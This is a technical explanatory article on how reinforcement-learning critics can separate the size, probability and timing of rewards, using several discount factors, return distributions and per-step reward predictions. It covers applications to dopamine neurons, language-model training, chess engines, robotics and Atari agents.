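Together, the return distribution, which separates the rows, and the second average, which separates the columns, identify all four futures. If the engineer knows that there is at most one reward, of a fixed size and at a fixed step, they can also calculate its size, delay and probability. For C, the distribution gives a probability of one half and a discounted size of 1.62. The average return is 0.81 at γ = 0.9 and 0.0023 at γ = 0.5, which gives a delay of 10 steps, so the reward is 1.62/0.9¹⁰ = 4.646.

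Returns can vary even when the reward itself is certain. Future F always gives 1.586, at either step 1 or step 20, so its return at γ = 0.9 is either 1.43 or 0.19. An engineer who saw only these two returns could mistake F for a gamble between a large and a small immediate reward. Tano and colleagues make this point with a similar task, in which the agent gets either a near reward or a far one. Moving the far reward one step closer and multiplying its size by γ leaves the return distribution unchanged.

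The return can also be certain when the agent doesn't know what reward it will get or when. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent gets A's reward or B's. At γ = 0.9 the return is 0.81 either way, so a distributional critic correctly predicts a return of 0.81 with certainty.

### How far the combination reaches

This coin toss has the same expected reward at each step as a future that always gives half of each reward, 0.5 at step 2 and 1.162 at step 10, so averages can't distinguish them. At γ = 0.9, both futures always return 0.81, so the engineer needs the return distribution at a second discount factor to tell them apart. At γ = 0.5, the coin toss returns either 0.25 or 0.0023, while the other future always returns 0.126.

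If a run contains at most one reward, the return distributions at all discount factors determine everything about its size and timing. Let M be the reward's size and T the step at which it arrives, with M = 0 if it never comes. The return is Mγᵀ, and the average of its k-th power is

E[(Mγᵀ)ᵏ] = E[Mᵏ(γᵏ)ᵀ]

The left side comes from the return distribution at γ. The right side is an ordinary value with discount factor γᵏ and every reward replaced by its k-th power. As γ runs from 0 to 1, so does γᵏ, so these values make up the whole value curve for the k-th powers. That curve determines the average k-th power of the reward at each step.

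For k = 1, these averages are the expected reward profile. For k = 2, they are the average squared rewards, which are enough to tell A from D. At step 2, A's average is 1 and D's is ½ × 2² = 2. If the rewards are bounded, the averages for all k together determine how likely each reward size is at each step. This is the joint distribution of size and time, which also shows, for example, whether late rewards tend to be larger.

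With several rewards in a run, even the return distributions at all discount factors can leave some futures indistinguishable. The variance of the return, which measures its spread, is

Var(Σ γᵗrₜ) = Σₙ γⁿ · [sum of Cov(rₛ, rₜ) over all s and t with s + t = n]

The covariance Cov(rₛ, rₜ) is positive if the rewards at steps s and t tend to be high together. When s = t, it is the variance of a single reward. Varying γ separates terms with different n = s + t, but not the pairs of steps within one term. For example, steps 0 and 3 have the same total as steps 1 and 2, so only the sum of their covariances affects the variance.

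Two different futures can have the same distribution of discounted returns at every discount factor. Suppose the rewards at steps 0 to 3 are jointly normal, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. In one future, the rewards at steps 0 and 3 have a covariance of 0.5 and all other pairs are independent. In the other, the rewards at steps 1 and 2 have that covariance instead. For any discount factor γ, both returns are normally distributed with an average of 0 and a variance of 1 + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ + γ⁶.

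Return distributions also can't separate equal rewards from different sources, such as a diamond and a sapling collected at the same step.

### Asking whether each reward exceeds a threshold

Tano and colleagues propose a code that can recover probabilities from ordinary averages. Each unit has a discount factor γ and a threshold θ. It learns with the usual temporal-difference rule, but instead of the reward it receives 1 if the reward is above the threshold and 0 otherwise. Its value converges to

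V(θ, γ) = Σ γᵗ · P(rₜ > θ)

Every reward above a unit's threshold now counts as 1, so size no longer gets mixed up with probability. For C, units with a threshold of 3 learn 0.174 at γ = 0.9 and 0.00049 at γ = 0.5. The two-factor formula gives a delay of 10 steps, and 0.174/0.9¹⁰ gives a probability of one half. For B, the same units learn 0 because its reward of 2.323 never exceeds the threshold. Units with thresholds of 4 and 5 would show that C's reward is between 4 and 5.

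With enough discount factors, the engineer can invert the values for each threshold to find the probability that the reward exceeds it at each future step. Subtracting the results for neighbouring thresholds gives the probability that the reward falls between them.

The paper proves two lemmas about what else can be computed from these values. The first gives the ordinary value at γ without any inversion. If there are finitely many possible rewards and the thresholds are very close together, the ordinary value is found by multiplying each threshold by V at the threshold below it minus V at that threshold, then adding up the products.

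The second lemma recovers the return distribution for tasks that end with their only reward, such as chess, Pong or a maze with one goal. Every run must end within a known number of steps. For any return v other than 0,

P(return = v) = Σₜ P(rₜ = v/γᵗ)

For the coin toss between A and B, a return of 0.81 at γ = 0.9 can come from a reward of 1 at step 2 or a reward of 2.323 at step 10. Each has a probability of one half, so the formula correctly gives a probability of 1. The lemma assumes that every run ends in a reward. This isn't true of C and D, where the remaining probability is that of a return of 0.

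The same values still work if the task changes. In one simulation, the agent had an even chance of a near reward of 0.6 or a far reward of 1. The researchers then shortened the task so that the far reward no longer came. The threshold code could recompute the return distribution immediately by leaving out the later steps. A critic that had learned expectiles, the estimates described above with two learning rates each, had to learn again from experience.

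The second lemma doesn't cover runs with several rewards that are correlated over time, so Tano and colleagues add a third property, a memory of length n. A unit with this memory compares its threshold with a discounted sum of consecutive rewards,

Rₜⁿ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿrₜ₊ₙ

Inversion gives the engineer the probability distribution of this sum for every starting step. In the example with four normal rewards, the sum over steps 1 and 2 would vary more if those two rewards were the linked pair. If the sum covers the entire run, its distribution is the full return distribution.

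The memory has several drawbacks. Each update happens n steps late, so for states near the end of a run, updates continue after the run has finished. With ten discount factors, ten thresholds and ten memory lengths, the code needs a thousand units, where an expectile critic might use ten. The stored sums also use a fixed discount factor, so they give the return distribution only for that factor. Tano and colleagues describe a variant without this restriction, but leave a practical way of computing it to future work.

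Noise is a problem for this inversion too. In the paper's appendices, Tano and colleagues use an example with a reward of 1 at steps 1 and 8. Noisy values require smoothing, which makes the recovered rewards smaller and more spread out in time, especially at longer delays. Thresholds don't restore the lost precision in time, but they help correct the sizes because the probabilities of all possible rewards at a step must add up to 1.

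### Time and size in dopamine neurons

*Signatures and Consequences of Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Sousa, 2024) combines the two approaches differently, giving each estimate its own discount factor and separate learning rates for good and bad surprises. The thesis also tests whether dopamine neurons vary in both ways. The Champalimaud Foundation's *Many Possible Futures* (2025) reports that the study later appeared in *Nature*.

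Mice learned five odour cues. Four predicted 4.5 microlitres of water after 0, 1.5, 3 or 6 seconds. The fifth predicted water after 3 seconds, but the amount could be 1, 2.75, 4.5, 6.25 or 8 microlitres, with an average of 4.5. The fifth cue and the certain 3-second cue therefore had the same delay and average amount, like futures A and D.

The researchers recorded 43 dopamine neurons in six mice. They estimated each neuron's discount factor from its responses to the cues for different delays. (Five neurons had estimates above 1, as if waiting made the water more valuable, but the researchers had recorded three of these without the 0-second cue.) They also found each neuron's reversal point, the amount of water at which its response changed from a decrease to an increase. A neuron with a high reversal point responds as if the expected amount of water were large.

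The reversal points varied about three times as much after the uncertain cue as after the certain one, as they should if the neurons represent a range of possible rewards. There were also signs of this range before the water arrived. After Sousa corrected for differences in discounting and overall response strength, the neurons' responses to the uncertain cue correlated with their reversal points. Sousa also used activity from 200 to 650 milliseconds after each cue began to decode a map of how likely each amount of water was at each delay. The maps closely matched the true rewards.

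On trials when the mice began licking earlier, the decoded time was also earlier. After larger recent rewards, the decoded amount was larger but the decoded time stayed the same.

However, Sousa decoded time and amount separately and multiplied the two distributions to get each map. This was correct for these cues, because the amount never depended on the delay. It would fail for the coin toss between A and B, where multiplying would give a probability of one quarter each to a small late reward and a large early one, although neither can happen. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the neurons encode how amount depends on delay. Sousa proposes testing this with a cue for which amount and delay are correlated, and thinks that with enough neurons the map could be decoded without multiplying.

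The close match is also weaker evidence than it seems. Sousa chose the smoothing that made the decoded times best match the true ones, and decoded the amounts using a correlation found in the same recordings.

How the neurons learn the range is also uncertain. Tano and colleagues simulated neurons that used thresholds, then decoded them as if the neurons had learned expectiles. The decoder recovered the reward distribution about as well as from real expectiles, provided the thresholds lay near common rewards. Successful decoding is therefore not enough to identify the learning rule.

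### What a map of time and size is good for

Sousa simulated a mouse choosing between three feeding patches. The first gave a reward of 2.5 soon, the second gave either 1 or 4 soon, and the third gave 4 later. At dawn the mouse had less time left, which Sousa modelled by lowering the discount factor from 1 to 0.6. When hungry, the mouse valued the square of the reward instead of the reward itself.

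The first two patches have the same average reward, 2.5, but their average squared rewards are 6.25 and 8.5, so a hungry mouse should choose the second. An agent with the map could adapt to dawn, hunger or both on the first trial by reweighting the rewards it already predicted. An ordinary temporal-difference agent had to relearn its values after every change. An agent with a successor representation, which predicts discounted visits to future states, adapted at once to hunger but not to dawn.

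These comparisons don't show that every change requires the full map. An agent with average values at several discount factors could have handled dawn by switching to its head for γ = 0.6, but Sousa didn't test one. Such an agent would still have valued the first two patches equally when the mouse was hungry.

### Separating patience from caution

Moghimi and colleagues use return distributions at several discount factors to vary an agent's attitude to delay independently of its attitude to risk. They illustrate why this matters with the grid whose six end cells differ in delay and payoff. One agent discounts exponentially, with γ = 0.8, and another discounts hyperbolically, dividing a reward at step t by 1 + t. Each agent either maximizes the average return or is moderately or strongly risk-averse.

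For the risk-averse agents, a return G is worth

−(1/β) · ln E[e^(−βG)]

where a higher β means more caution. The formula gives bad outcomes extra weight. At γ = 0.8, an even chance of 70 or nothing at step 3 has an average of 17.92, but with β = 0.5 it is worth only 1.39. The six combinations of discounting and caution lead to six different choices:

| Step of reward | Possible payoffs | Agent that chooses it |
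|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 or 0 | Hyperbolic, maximizes the average |
| 3 | 70 or 0 | Exponential, maximizes the average |
| 5 | 40 or 10 | Exponential, moderately risk-averse |
| 7 | 20 for certain | Exponential, strongly risk-averse |
| 9 | 70 or 20 | Hyperbolic, moderately risk-averse |
| 11 | 40 or 30 | Hyperbolic, strongly risk-averse |

Compared with exponential discounting, hyperbolic discounting makes the agent that maximizes the average choose an earlier reward, but makes the risk-averse agents choose later ones. A reward delayed from step 1 to step 3 keeps 50% of its weight under hyperbolic discounting and 64% under exponential discounting. If it is delayed from step 7 to step 11, it keeps 67% under hyperbolic discounting and 41% under exponential. The risk-averse agents have already rejected the risky early rewards, so the slower decline of hyperbolic discounting at longer delays affects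 them more.

For larger tasks, the agent approximates hyperbolic discounting by learning a return distribution at each of several exponential discount factors and combining the distributions by rank. It adds the worst returns at one discount factor to the worst at the others, and the best to the best. Combining by rank is exact only if the same runs are best at every discount factor.

Suppose the agent has an even chance of receiving a reward of 1 at step 2 or a reward of 4 at step 10. At γ = 0.9 the late reward gives the higher return (1.395 against 0.81), but at γ = 0.5 the early one does (0.25 against 0.004). If both discount factors have a weight of one half, the true combined returns are 0.53 and 0.70. Combining by rank gives 0.41 and 0.82, which has the correct average but overstates the risk. Learning which returns occur together in the same run would correct this, and Moghimi and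 colleagues mention learning this joint distribution as future work.

They tested the approach on 50 Atari games against a variant that, like the agent of Fedus and colleagues, restarts the same hyperbolic weights at every step. Because hyperbolic discounting is steepest at the start, such an agent may abandon a plan it preferred earlier. The new agent changes the weights as time passes, so it keeps valuing rewards as it did at the start. It did better in 39 games, with an average improvement of 39.89% and a median of 18.14%. These gains come from making the agent's choices consistent over time, and don't show that separating risk from delay helps.

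In a simulated investment task that tested attitudes to risk and delay together, an agent could pay for an early goal, a late goal, or both if it had enough money. When the late goal was worth twice as much as the early one, hyperbolic discounting made an agent that maximized its average payoff more likely to pay for the early one. Discounting had less effect on a strongly risk-averse agent, which already tended to pay for a goal as soon as it could. An observer who saw only the risk-averse agent's choices could easily mistake its risk aversion for impatience.

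## What changes when the critic does not discount?

Most of the critics discussed so far use a discount factor below 1, but critics for language models usually don't discount (γ = 1). When a language model is trained with reinforcement learning, the model is the policy, the text so far is the state, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. In maths and programming tasks, an automatic checker typically gives a reward of 1 if the finished response is correct and 0 if it is wrong, with no rewards along the way. Responses have a maximum length, so the total reward stays finite without discounting. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all training frameworks for language models use γ = 1 and that researchers rarely explore other values.

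### The value as a chance of success

Without discounting, a successful response has a return of 1 and a failed one has a return of 0. The average return is therefore the share of responses that succeed:

V₁(s) = P(success from s)

*TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a partly written response without discounting. The reward's size is known and its delay carries no weight, so there is no risk of confusing a large late reward with a small early one. A distributional critic would add nothing, because the reward is either 1 or 0 and the chance of a 1 determines the chance of a 0.

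Without discounting, the value doesn't reflect delay. It can be 0.6 whether the model is ten tokens from the end or ten thousand. Nikulkov (2026) points out in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* that the expected outcome depends on the policy that writes the rest. A value of 0.6 therefore doesn't mean that the text so far is 60% likely to be right, since a strong model might notice an early mistake and correct it.

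Changes in the value are easier to interpret than with discounting, because the value no longer grows just because a reward gets closer. A perfect critic's value changes only when a new token makes success more or less likely. Wang and colleagues use Bayes' rule to show by how much:

ln[V₁(s′)/(1 − V₁(s′))] − ln[V₁(s)/(1 − V₁(s))] = ln[P(token | success)/P(token | failure)]

Suppose the value is 0.6 (odds of 3 to 2) and the next token is twice as likely in responses that will succeed as in those that will fail. The odds then double to 3 to 1, and the value rises to 0.75.

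Real critics follow these changes poorly. Wang and colleagues estimated the true chance of success at several points in a response by having the model write many continuations from each. In one maths problem, the chance fell by 0.992 after a wrong claim, while the critic's value rose by 0.036. During training, an ordinary critic's accuracy on the direction of change fell from 50.34% to 45.91%, no better than guessing. Their own critic, which adds up one output per token to get the log-odds, was right 52.71% of the time in a controlled comparison, compared with 50.70% for an ordinary critic trained with the same loss. Small rises and falls in a critic's value may therefore not reflect real changes in the chance of success.

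### What one discounted head would add

Let T be the number of steps until the reward arrives. A second head with a discount factor γ below 1 would learn

V_γ = E[γᵀ · 1(success)] = P(success) · E[γᵀ | success]

where 1(success) is 1 if the response succeeds and 0 otherwise. Dividing by V₁ removes the chance of success:

V_γ/V₁ = E[γᵀ | success]

This ratio measures how soon success comes in the runs that succeed. It is close to 1 if success comes almost at once and close to 0 if it takes a very long time.

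We can also read the ratio as a probability if we treat discounting as a risk that the run ends early. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) gives this risk as 1 − γ at each step. V_γ is then the chance of succeeding before a random cut-off, and the ratio is the share of successful runs that would finish before the cut-off. At γ = 0.995, the cut-off comes after 200 tokens on average.

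The table gives the values for five possible futures. The last column uses the two-factor formula, which simplifies to ln(V_γ/V₁)/ln γ when the other discount factor is 1.

| Future | V₁ | V at γ = 0.995 | Ratio | Delay from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain success after 200 tokens | 1 | 0.367 | 0.367 | 200 |
| 36.7% chance of immediate success | 0.367 | 0.367 | 1 | 0 |
| 60% chance of success, after 10 tokens | 0.6 | 0.571 | 0.951 | 10 |
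| 60% chance of success, after 1,000 tokens | 0.6 | 0.004 | 0.007 | 1,000 |
| 60% chance of success, after 10 or 1,000 tokens equally often | 0.6 | 0.287 | 0.479 | 147 |

The first two futures have the same value at γ = 0.995, but at γ = 1 the sure, late success is worth 1 and the uncertain, early one is worth 0.367. The averages at these two values of γ are therefore enough to tell the two futures apart. This works because every success is worth exactly 1, so a larger reward can't make up for a smaller probability.

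In the last row, the average delay is 505 tokens, but the formula gives only 147 because the early successes have most of the weight, as in future F. A discount factor closer to 1 reduces this error. At γ = 0.9999, the formula gives 493 tokens.

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, prove a related approximation for discount factors very close to 1. In the notation used here, it is

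V_γ ≈ P(success) · (1 − (1 − γ) · E[T | success])

The first factor is V₁, so the ratio would give the average delay. The approximation works only if (1 − γ) times the delay is small. If success is certain and comes after 200 tokens, the approximation gives 0.98 at γ = 0.9999, correct to two decimal places, but 0 at γ = 0.995, where the true value is 0.367.

Choosing γ involves the same trade-off as before. If the ratio is 1% too high, the estimated delay is about 2 tokens too short at γ = 0.995 and about 100 tokens too short at γ = 0.9999. But at γ = 0.995, a certain success after 10,000 tokens is worth less than 10⁻²¹. The ratio is also unreliable when success is unlikely, because both values are small.

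The second head would need no extra data. Once a response is finished, the head's training target at each token is the final reward multiplied by γ once for each remaining step. Both heads would learn from the same responses, so they would estimate the value of the same policy.

The ratio contains no information about failures, because they add 0 to both values. If the model succeeds after 200 tokens in 60% of runs and fails after 8,000 in the rest, the ratio still gives 200. To include failures, a third head could learn from a discounted reward of 1 at the end of every response, right or wrong. Subtracting V_γ from its value would leave the part that comes from failures.

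### Partial credit, penalties and repeated rewards

The value is a chance of success only if each run earns a single reward of 0 or 1. If the checker gives partial credit, a value of 0.6 could mean a certain score of 0.6 or a 60% chance of full marks. Nikulkov's critic doesn't discount, and it predicts the score a reward model will give the finished response. A reward model is a network trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. Its scores can take many values, so the critic's output is an expected score, not a probability.

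The ratio also becomes harder to interpret, because higher scores count for more in it and negative scores can make the calculated delay meaningless, as losses did in the earlier examples. Adding a constant to every score also changes the ratio, and the zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary because the usual training method uses only the difference between two scores.

Length penalties make it hard to tell delay from probability again, even at γ = 1. With a penalty of 0.0001 per token, a certain success after 4,000 tokens is worth 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, the same as a 60% chance of immediate success. A head with γ = 0.995 would separate the two futures, since the first would be worth about −0.02 and the second 0.6. But the ratio of the first future's values at the two discount factors is negative, so the formula can't give its delay.

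Some length limits avoid this problem. Yang and colleagues describe ThinkPrune, which gives no reward to responses above a maximum length. The reward is still 0 or 1, so the value is the chance of a correct answer within the limit. For graduated penalties, the engineer could train one head on correctness alone and another on the penalty.

If a run can earn several rewards of 1, the undiscounted value is their expected number. A program rewarded for each bug it fixes would have a value of 0.6 whether it had a 60% chance of fixing one bug or a 30% chance of fixing two. The ratio would then average over all the rewards, without showing which ones occur in the same run.

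### How a chess engine separates its expectations

Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), an open-source chess engine based on DeepMind's AlphaZero, has dealt with the problems of partial credit and invisible delay by adding outputs. According to Lc0's *Alphazero Primer*, AlphaZero's value is a single expected result between −1 for a loss and 1 for a win, with 0 for a draw. A value of 0 can therefore mean a certain draw or an even chance of winning and losing.

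Lc0 instead predicts the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. The search still needs one number to compare moves, which in the simplest case is

Q = P(win) − P(loss)

Lc0's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) gives an example output of 39.5% for a win, 32.4% for a draw and 28.1% for a loss, so Q is 0.114. A position with an 11.4% chance of a win and an 88.6% chance of a draw would have the same Q but be much safer. The same page compares two drawn games from a championship final. In one, the rival engine Stockfish rated the position exactly equal from move 22 on, while Lc0 gave both sides solid winning chances until move 50. In the other, Lc0 predicted a draw early.

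According to Lc0 (2023), the project introduced these probabilities in February 2019 and a "moves left" output, which predicts how much longer the game will last, in April 2020. Without discounting, a certain win in five moves has the same value as one in fifty, so an engine may move its pieces back and forth without making progress. The release announcement, Lc0 (2020), lists shorter wins as one intended use of the output, along with better time management and information for human users.

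The engine gives this output little weight when it chooses moves. According to Lc0's *Engine parameters*, the default settings limit the bonus for a shorter win or a longer loss to 0.03 and apply it only if Q is above 0.80 or below −0.80. Users can display the result probabilities and the predicted number of moves.

Unlike V_γ/V₁, the moves-left output covers games with any result. If a quick win and a long draw are equally likely, the predicted length matches neither game. The threshold largely avoids this problem in the search, because a Q above 0.80 means the chance of winning is above 80%, so most of the predicted length comes from wins.

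### Current practice with language models

Many language models are now trained without a critic. *LE CRITIQUE* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) explains that critics require extra infrastructure and that methods without them often do better when the critic is inaccurate. GRPO, a popular example, samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. That average estimates the chance of success from the prompt, and the lengths of the successful responses show how long success takes. But GRPO gives every token in a response the same credit, whereas a critic can reveal where a response went wrong.

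Venkatraman and colleagues give critics information the policy doesn't have, to make them more useful. When the model solves a sudoku, for example, their critic sees the completed grid. This improved training, but it changes what the value means. The value may fall as soon as the model enters a wrong number, long before the model could have noticed the mistake.

These critics use γ = 1, as do those of Nikulkov and of Wang and colleagues. *SHAPE* (2026) instead lowers the discount factor from 1 towards a fixed minimum as a segment of reasoning gets longer, to encourage concise reasoning. Ayoub and colleagues also discount the reward for a correct answer, and their models gave shorter responses without losing accuracy. They warn that too low a discount factor can favour a quick policy that succeeds less often. They trained with GRPO, which has no critic, so they had no pair of critic values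 to compare.

No one appears to have published a test of a discounted head trained beside an undiscounted critic to read how soon a language model will succeed. In the closest work, *Zero-Overhead Introspection for Adaptive Test-Time Compute*, Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2025) argue that a single confidence score isn't enough to decide which of several attempts to continue, because an unpromising attempt may be worth finishing if it is nearly done. Their model therefore uses spare outputs to predict, at every token, the joint distribution of the final reward and the remaining length. The predicted reward is a learned checker's estimate that the answer is right. The joint distribution also shows how long failures take, which V_γ/V₁ does not.

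The predictions were informative but far from exact. For 20 competition maths questions, Manvi and colleagues compared the distribution predicted at the start with the results of 256 actual responses to each. For the model Qwen3-1.7B, the total variation distance between the two was 0.46, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 means no overlap.

They then used the predictions to manage up to eight parallel attempts at each problem. On the AIME 2024 maths competition, Qwen3-1.7B got 65.8% right, compared with 43.3% when they stopped attempts based on expected reward alone, and it used slightly less computation. The advantage was much smaller for another model, at 60.9% against 57.5%. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of predicting length, because the first method weighed rewards against computation while the second used a fixed cut-off.

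A language model's internal activity contains some information about how much text remains, even if no output reports it. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to predict the number of tokens remaining. On natural-language datasets, its error was 57% to 88% of a statistical baseline's. When the model wrote a word such as "Wait", which signals that it is about to reconsider, the prediction rose by more than 70 tokens on average. The study probed the model that writes the text, not a critic.

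### Time to completion in robotics

Some robot models predict the delay directly. *RynnValue* (2026) uses a robot's camera images and a written instruction to estimate how long the robot will take to complete the task. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 114 methods for judging robot behaviour, describes another model that counts the remaining control steps. A prediction of 12 seconds doesn't show how likely the robot is to finish at all, whereas an undiscounted critic's value reflects that likelihood but not the delay.

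The time remaining also depends on how fast the robot works. Liang and colleagues note that a slow but correct robot needs more time to finish than a fast one at the same stage of the task. *RynnValue* learns from the timestamps of recorded tasks, so pauses affect its predictions too.

Other models have several outputs. Robometer, for example, has separate heads for progress, success and preference between two attempts. In the survey's illustration, the success output rises to 1 only when the task is finished, so it shows whether the robot has already succeeded. Combining it with a time estimate would therefore not give the chance of eventual success.

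Liang and colleagues also tested 27 models on 1,117 videos of real robots. When a robot kept moving without achieving anything, or undid earlier progress, most of the models' progress scores followed elapsed time more closely than the state of the task. Training on successful demonstrations encourages this mistake, because in those recordings a later moment is almost always closer to the goal.

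## Is it better to predict each future reward directly?

An engineer who uses several discount factors has to work back from the values to the rewards. The main alternative is to train the critic to output the expected reward at each future step. Towers and colleagues do this with a method they call temporal reward decomposition.

### One output for each step

Their critic has N + 1 outputs for every action. The first N are the discounted average rewards at the next N steps, and the last is the discounted total of everything after that. With N = 3, the outputs are

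E[r₀], γE[r₁], γ²E[r₂] and E[γ³r₃ + γ⁴r₄ + …]

The predictions for the next N rewards and the prediction for everything after them add up to the ordinary Q-value, so the agent can choose actions as before. The proof takes the first N rewards out of the average of the sum one at a time and leaves the rest together. A Q-value can't be split back into these predictions, so the engineer can't calculate them from an existing critic and has to train a new one.

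Towers and colleagues illustrate this with a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 or down past four coins worth 1 each. They use γ = 0.95. The last column adds the value at a second discount factor:

| Route | Discounted rewards at steps 0 to 4 | Value at γ = 0.95 | Value at γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up, to the chest | 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26 | 3.26 | 0.25 |
| Down, past the coins | 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81 | 3.52 | 0.94 |

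The values at 0.95 are close, but the lists are very different, and the one for the coins shows four separate rewards. A second discount factor also separates the routes. For the chest, the two-factor formula correctly gives a reward of 4 at step 4. For the coins, it gives a single reward of 3.92 after 2.1 steps, which summarizes the timing fairly but hides that there are four rewards. A third head at γ = 0.7 would have a value of 1.77, whereas a single reward would produce 1.88, so a prediction error of 6% could hide the mistake of treating the coins as one reward.

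### Learning from a shifted list

The critic learns the list with a version of temporal-difference learning. A reward two steps away now will be one step away after the next move, so each output learns from the output one place earlier in the next state's list, multiplied by γ. The first output learns from the reward the agent receives. The last output learns from the sum of the next state's last two outputs, because both cover rewards too far from the current state to have their own place.

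Suppose the drone's critic has N = 3. After the first move down, the correct outputs are 1, 0.95, 0.90 and, for the remainder, 0.86. The move earned nothing, so the first target for the starting state is 0. The other targets are 0.95 × 1 = 0.95, 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90 and, for the remainder, 0.95 × (0.90 + 0.86) = 1.67. The four targets add up to 3.52, the correct value of the starting state.

Towers and colleagues first tried the simpler approach of training only the sum of the outputs. The outputs didn't converge to the right list, which is unsurprising because any list with the correct sum would have satisfied that rule.

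All the outputs use the same next action, the one whose list has the highest total, so they describe a single policy. Heads that each maximize their own discounted value may describe different policies.

For long tasks, one output can cover a group of w steps. With groups of two and N = 2, the drone's lists become 0, 0 and 3.26 for the chest, and 0.95, 1.76 and 0.81 for the coins. The engineer can see that the first coin comes at step 0 or 1 but can no longer tell which.

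### Retraining Atari agents

Towers and colleagues tested the method on Breakout, Space Invaders and Ms. Pacman, using published DQN agents as teachers. Each new agent first learned from its teacher's stored experience, then played the game itself for 4 million steps. An extra term in the training rule kept its choices close to the teacher's. They tried 5 to 25 single-step outputs, as well as groups of up to six steps, and ran each version three times. All versions came close to the teachers' scores. The researchers had expected longer lists of outputs to need more training, but found no sign that they did.

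For one run with 25 single-step outputs, they give these scores:

| Game | Teacher | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 386.9 | 399.0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,324 | 1,444 |
| Ms. Pacman | 2,433 | 2,756 |

The extra outputs seem to do little harm, but a single run isn't enough to show that the method improves play. Training slowed by about 10%, from 274 to 248 steps per second, partly because the computer also had to run the teacher.

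### Three kinds of explanation

The researchers then trained agents with 40 single-step outputs and used these outputs to explain the agents' decisions. The most direct explanation is a bar chart of the expected reward at each step, with the discount divided out. In one Space Invaders state, the chart had clear peaks about 6 and 15 steps ahead. A third reward was spread over two steps and a fourth over about ten. This fits the game, because the agent must wait between shots and small uncertainties about timing add up.

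They also made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a chosen output. In one state of Breakout, a game where the agent bounces a ball to break bricks, the ball mattered most for the predicted reward one step ahead, while the bricks mattered more for the predicted reward 40 steps ahead. In another state the pattern was reversed, and the researchers could not say why.

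Towers and colleagues compared two actions by subtracting one action's list of predicted rewards from the other's. In the submarine game Seaquest, firing at once brought a reward slightly sooner than waiting did, and after that the two lists were nearly the same. They concluded that waiting made no long-term difference. The chart supports this only for the next 40 steps, because any later difference would be in the last output.

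That last output can contain most of the value. These agents use γ = 0.99, so if rewards come steadily, the first 40 steps make up only a third of the total. The remainder is a single number, as ambiguous as an ordinary value. For example, a remainder of 0.605 could come from a reward of 1 at step 50 or a reward of 2.73 at step 150.

### When an expected reward is a probability

Towers and colleagues also read the height of each bar as the agent's confidence that it will get a reward at that step. This works because DQN's training clips all Atari rewards to between −1 and 1. In a game with only positive whole-number scores, the reward at any step is then 0 or 1, so an average of 0.8 means an 80% chance. However, the agent can't learn the real reward sizes from clipped rewards, because a target worth 10 points and one worth 200 both count as 1.

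A predicted reward can't be read as a probability if a step can bring either a gain or a loss. A 60% chance of 1 and a 20% chance of −1 average to 0.4, the same as a 40% chance of 1 with no chance of a loss. The reading also fails when one prediction covers several steps, because 0.8 could be an 80% chance of one reward or a 40% chance of two.

Even with clipped rewards, the outputs are only estimates. Towers (2025), in *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*, includes a Breakout state with a predicted reward of 1.03, which can't be a probability. The thesis also uses the language model GPT-4o to turn the charts into sentences. In another Breakout state, the highest bar was 0.27, but GPT-4o's sentence described the agent as likely to break a brick, with a high level of confidence, even though the prompt included an explanation that the bars were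 probabilities.

A low, wide peak is also hard to interpret. In one Seaquest state, the prediction was low and spread out around step 5. Towers and colleagues don't know whether more training would have made such predictions sharper or whether randomness in the game prevents this. The width of the peak may therefore reflect incomplete training rather than the agent's uncertainty about timing.

### Adding one step at a time

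Ruggeri and colleagues obtain the profile another way, using fixed-horizon temporal-difference learning. Richard Sutton described the basic procedure in 1988 but didn't test it, because the computation required grows with the number of steps. De Asis, Chan, Sutton and colleagues developed it for modern networks in *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

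A fixed-horizon value Vₕ counts only the next h rewards. V₀ is always 0, and each longer horizon learns from the one before:

Vₕ(s) ← Vₕ(s) + α[r + γVₕ₋₁(s′) − Vₕ(s)]

Subtracting the value for one horizon from the value for the next gives the discounted average reward at a single step. In the corridor from the first section, where the agent gets 1 as it leaves Z, V₁ and V₂ at X are 0 and V₃ is 0.81. The difference between V₃ and V₂, 0.81, is the discounted reward at step 2, and dividing it by 0.9² gives the reward of 1.

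Learning in this way is also more stable. An ordinary critic learns from its own estimates, and the errors can feed on themselves when a network learns from experience that another policy gathered. With fixed horizons, V₁ learns only from real rewards, V₂ from V₁, and so on. De Asis and colleagues tested this on a seven-state problem designed to make ordinary temporal-difference learning diverge, and their estimates for a horizon of 100 steps converged. In the game Lunar Lander, a network with 64 horizons improved more steadily than DQN. (They ran both without the slowly updated copy of the network that DQN normally uses for its targets.)

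Subtracting each horizon's value from the next gives a real reward profile only if all the values are for the same policy. De Asis and colleagues also have a version that chooses the best action separately for each horizon. Suppose an agent without discounting can end the run now for a reward of 1 or wait one step for a reward of 3. The best value for one step is 1 and the best value for two steps is 3, so subtracting gives a reward of 1 now and 2 at the next step, which no policy can earn. Ruggeri and colleagues avoid the problem by explaining the value of one given policy.

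### Predicting events

Ruggeri and colleagues call their method temporal policy decomposition. It can predict the average of any number that describes a step, not just the reward. If the number is 1 when an event happens and 0 otherwise, its average is the probability that the event happens at that step. The engineer doesn't have to clip any rewards to read it as a probability.

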